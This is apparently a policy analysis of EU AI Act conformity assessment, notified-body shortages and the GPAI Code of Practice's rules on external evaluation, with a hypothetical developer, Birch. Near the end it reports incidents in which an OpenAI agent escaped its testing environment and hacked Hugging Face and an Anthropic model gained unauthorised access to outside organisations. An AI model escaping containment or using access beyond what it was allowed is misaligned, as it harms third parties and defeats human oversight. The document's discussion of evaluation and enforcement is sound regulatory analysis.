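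Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned after the provisional deal on the omnibus that designation procedures might not start until early 2027 because EU and national rules were missing (*Artificial intelligance council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*). Germany's upper house cleared the country's implementing law only in July 2026, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), and TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, immediately called for designation procedures to be set up quickly. The number of bodies designated for the AI Act is therefore probably still very small, and may be zero.

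The omnibus is meant to speed up designation by letting a body apply once under both the AI Act and a product law, where the product law allows it. Each designation now uses a list of codes, so a body might qualify for remote biometric identification using images and video but not for generative AI.

Bodies that already assess medical devices and certain other products can also assess the AI in them before they have an AI Act designation, if their national authority has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation by January 28, 2028. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, this power lasts 18 months from July 2026. If so, it will expire about six months before the rules for AI in medical devices apply, and will help only manufacturers that want an early assessment. But the article itself sets a deadline only for applying, so bodies could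 argue that they may continue assessing AI while they wait for a decision.

Standards are also late. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, are still drafting them. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment in October 2025. Even a finished standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission publishes its reference. The omnibus gives delayed standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules and does not identify any as ready. The delay also worsens the shortage of notified bodies, because a company selling face identification cannot use internal control, and so needs a notified body, until suitable standards or common specifications exist.

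Some systems will avoid assessment for years because the high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date, unless its design changes significantly. If even one unit is on the market by then, the provider can keep selling identical units afterwards. If the stadium company made its first sale in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design without any notified body examining it. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2, 2030.

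### The experience with medical devices

Europe has relied on notified bodies for medical devices since the 1990s. The best-known failure involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received its implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and visited its premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not inspect the implants or the business records that could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it.

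In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The PIP case shows how little an announced visit and a set of documents can reveal about a company determined to lie. PIP also chose and paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, but the case doesn't prove that this made TÜV Rheinland lenient.

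The EU's newer medical device law requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years, but Annex VII of the AI Act does not. The tumour software would face unannounced audits because it follows the device procedure. The stadium system might not, so its provider could show the assessor one version of the model and sell another. The notified body can run its own tests, but these would help only if it tested the version customers use.

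Stricter device rules then produced a shortage of assessors. Existing notified bodies had to qualify again under the 2017 law, and manufacturers needed new certificates for products already on sale. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. More than 20,000 older certificates were due to expire by May 2024. In 2023, to keep devices available in hospitals, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation of the device rules found unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in patients' access to devices.

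Some of the same bodies will have to start assessing AI in medical devices in August 2028, while this work is still under way. Team-NB says there may be less than two years left to both designate the bodies and assess the devices.

### The argument over internal control

This shortage is the best argument for letting most providers assess themselves. In the recitals to the original act, EU legislators justified internal control by pointing to certifiers' limited experience outside product safety. An organisation that can test pacemakers may know little about judging whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly. If every provider of an Annex III system needed a certificate, useful systems could wait years for one, as medical devices did.

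Cost is a weaker argument against third-party assessment. When the Commission proposed the act in 2021, it estimated that verification would cost €3,000 to €7,500 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, roughly 2 to 4 percent of the system's price. Actual fees could be higher, especially while assessors are scarce, and delays would also cost providers money.

Critics reply that internal control leaves the judgement to the company that gains most from a favourable answer. Many of the act's requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, leave room for a generous reading. In 2021 the EU's data protection authorities asked for outside assessment of high-risk AI in general. A company that wrongly certifies its recruitment tool risks a fine, but a market surveillance authority has to find the problem first, and rejected applicants may never know the software was at fault.

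Medical device manufacturers object to outside AI checks for a different reason, since they already need a notified body. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, argues that a separate AI assessment of cancer-detection software would repeat work without making patients safer. This argument is strongest against a separate procedure, but under Article 43 the device assessor checks the device and AI rules together. The manufacturer still has to satisfy both.

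The Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The omnibus left such devices under the AI Act for now, but the proposal is still before the European Parliament, whose health committee voted on it on December 3, 2026. TÜV-Verband warned that day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks and would lose business if the EU required fewer.

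Under Article 43, the Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other Annex III uses, including recruitment, without a new law, unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Commission must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

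## External evaluation of general-purpose models under the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act does not require conformity assessment for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, but it does require providers to test the most capable ones. The voluntary Code of Practice adds that outsiders should usually test them too.

### What the act requires

The testing duty applies to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. Birch, the imaginary developer whose largest model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, has no duties under the Illinois act, but its model is well above the European threshold.

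The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to consider updating the threshold or to let providers contest the presumption quickly. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

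*Article 55*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, requires these providers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not specify who should evaluate the model, and a recital leaves the choice open because it refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate.

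Article 56 provides for codes of practice, and a provider can rely on one to show that it complies with Article 55. This is weaker than the presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard, but no such standard exists yet. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission by some other means that it complies.

### When outsiders must test a model

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, covers external evaluation in Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the chapter in full. Companies that sign the chapter must have independent external evaluators test a model before release, in addition to testing it themselves. They must repeat the external testing if later changes undermine the case that the model's risks are acceptable, unless the earlier tests still hold.

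The duty applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. A provider may therefore need several evaluators, since a team that is good at testing a model's hacking skills may know little about pathogens.

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and suitable information security. Independence means no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider and freedom from its control when reaching conclusions. The code does not say whether a fee creates financial dependence. One modest contract presumably would not, but a small firm that earned half its income from one developer could hardly be called independent. No public body accredits evaluators. The provider decides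 who is qualified and explains its choice to the AI Office.

A provider does not need outside evaluators for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication, or have completed the code's full risk assessment. The provider must also know it well and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

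- the provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm
- the model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk
- the provider knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

Because general capability counts, a clearly more capable model will not normally qualify for the exemption, even if it is no better at biology than its predecessor. The exemption is more useful for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. However, it does not require outsiders to have tested the reference model. That model could date from before July 2025, or its provider could have looked for evaluators and found none.

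The other exemption covers providers that search for external evaluators but cannot appoint any. The provider must start looking early and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. The code's example is a public call open for 20 business days, so a shorter or private search might also count. The code does not define "early" or specify what terms the provider must offer. Read literally, it would exempt a company that found nobody because it offered very low fees. The AI Office could reject that reading, because signatories must also interpret the code's measures in light of their purpose. A provider whose search genuinely fails may still release the model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

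### What evaluators can see

Outside evaluators must get adequate access, information, time and resources, under the same standards that apply to the company's own testers. Where appropriate, that access includes the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), its internal activity, and the version with the fewest safety measures. Testing that version matters because a model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain detailed information about them, and a determined user might get past the refusals.

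Under the code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most evaluations, not counting time spent searching for evaluators. The provider needs the evaluators' permission to store or analyse test inputs or outputs, which makes it harder to tune the model to the tests.

### A release under the code

Suppose Birch signs the code and plans to release a much more capable model in June. In early February it opens a four-week call for evaluators. Qualified teams apply to test for cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, but none applies to test for weapons. Birch appoints the three teams in March and gives them four weeks with a nearly finished model in April. That leaves May for fixes and further tests.

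Birch cannot call the model "similarly safe" on weapons, because the model's general scores are far above its predecessor's. Instead, Birch relies on its failed search for outside evaluators to justify the lack of outside tests. If its own tests show that the model gives almost as much help with weapons as Birch considers unacceptable, the lack of outside tests is a reason to add safeguards or wait, but Birch itself decides whether to do so.

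Suppose also that the cyber evaluators find the model is much better at breaking into company networks than Birch had thought. They cannot block the release. Under the code, Birch may go ahead only if it considers the risks acceptable, and it must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators influenced its decision.

Birch gives the AI Office this explanation in a Model Report, due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers Birch to be acting in good faith, Birch can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Only national security law can justify redactions. Among other things, the report must contain:

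- the reasons why Birch considers the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which they would no longer hold
- all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation
- the access and resources that outside evaluators had, unless they tell the AI Office themselves
- any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and why Birch chose them
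- if no outside evaluator took part, why an exemption applied.

Three outside teams took part in testing Birch's model, so Birch could argue that the wording of the last item does not require it to explain why none of them tested for weapons.

The public may learn much less, because signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code does not require the summary to include the evaluators' names or how much time they had.

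### Security reviews and access after release

The code is less demanding about outside checks on security. A provider needs regular independent security reviews only if it judges its own expertise inadequate, and it can instead use another measure that achieves the same objective.

After release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safety measures. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies to this requirement. Signatories may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Without these protections, researchers might lose their accounts for probing a model's weaknesses.

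The code does not require a compliance audit like the one in Illinois. A signatory must check at least once a year after a release whether it has followed its own safety framework, but it can do this itself. The code mentions third-party auditors only as a possible source of assurance for the company's leadership.

### Earlier drafts, objections and signatories

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models, including a separate one on independent external assessors. That commitment covered outside assessment of systemic risk broadly, including model evaluations. The final version has ten commitments for these providers, moves the external assessment duty to an appendix and limits it to model evaluations. It therefore does not require an outsider to check whether the company drew the right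 conclusions from its own tests, a check the Frontier Model Forum calls a confirmatory assessment.

interface, a European think tank, wanted the code to require outside assessment unless a four-week search found nobody qualified. It accepted that exemption because the field is young but, like supporters of audit mandates in California, expected a firm rule to draw newcomers into the market. The final text mentions the same period, since 20 business days is four weeks, but only as an example, and it also exempts similarly safe models. The think tank's proposal for an accreditation scheme is not in the code either.

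Technology companies objected during the drafting that compulsory outside testing went beyond the act. They were right that Article 55 does not expressly require it, but the code is voluntary and companies can show compliance in other ways. Because deep access creates a risk that someone will steal or leak an unreleased model, the code calls on providers to take security measures for the tests.

The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the external evaluation clause, so it made the same commitment on testing as OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Euronews, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. All of these companies must comply with Article 55 if they offer systemic-risk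 models in the EU, but those that did not sign the safety chapter can argue that internal testing is enough.

### Outside testing in practice

Developers used outside testers before the code existed, but often gave them only limited access. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared pre-release testing of eight companies' models with the code's requirements. Testing arrangements varied considerably between models, for example between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

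METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for several weeks before its release in August 2025 and could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI required the right to review and approve METR's public report. Google gave outside groups several weeks with a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they could only send it prompts and read the answers, and they did not test the final version. METR's access was closer to what the code describes. Google could have argued that prompts and answers were enough for the tests it wanted, since the code requires deeper access only "as appropriate".

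### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can first demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model. The European Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. A provider cannot avoid this testing by saying it found no evaluators, because the Commission chooses them.

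*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for such tests. The European Commission can demand access to the model's weights (its learned parameters), the computers that run it, and anything else the provider's employees can use. It can also require the provider to turn off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing.

When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible precaution, but it could rule out some of the best-qualified people, since developers already hire outside evaluators. The AI Office has few testers of its own. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety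 unit.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, a law-firm blog, 2026). For Birch, with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $60 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The fines are for breaking the act or obstructing the Commission, not for breaking the code itself. A signatory that skipped external evaluation would lose the easiest way to show that it complies with Article 55, but it could still argue that its own tests were sufficient.

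In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement. A Commission spokesman said in September that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received requests.

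OpenAI and Anthropic had to answer questions from the EU's AI Office about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests addressed "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations as early as that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

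Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company could therefore argue that the act did not yet apply to an unreleased model that escaped during testing. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. If the company is right, the AI Office might have no power to test a model until it is on the market, and pre-release testing would depend on evaluators the provider chooses.
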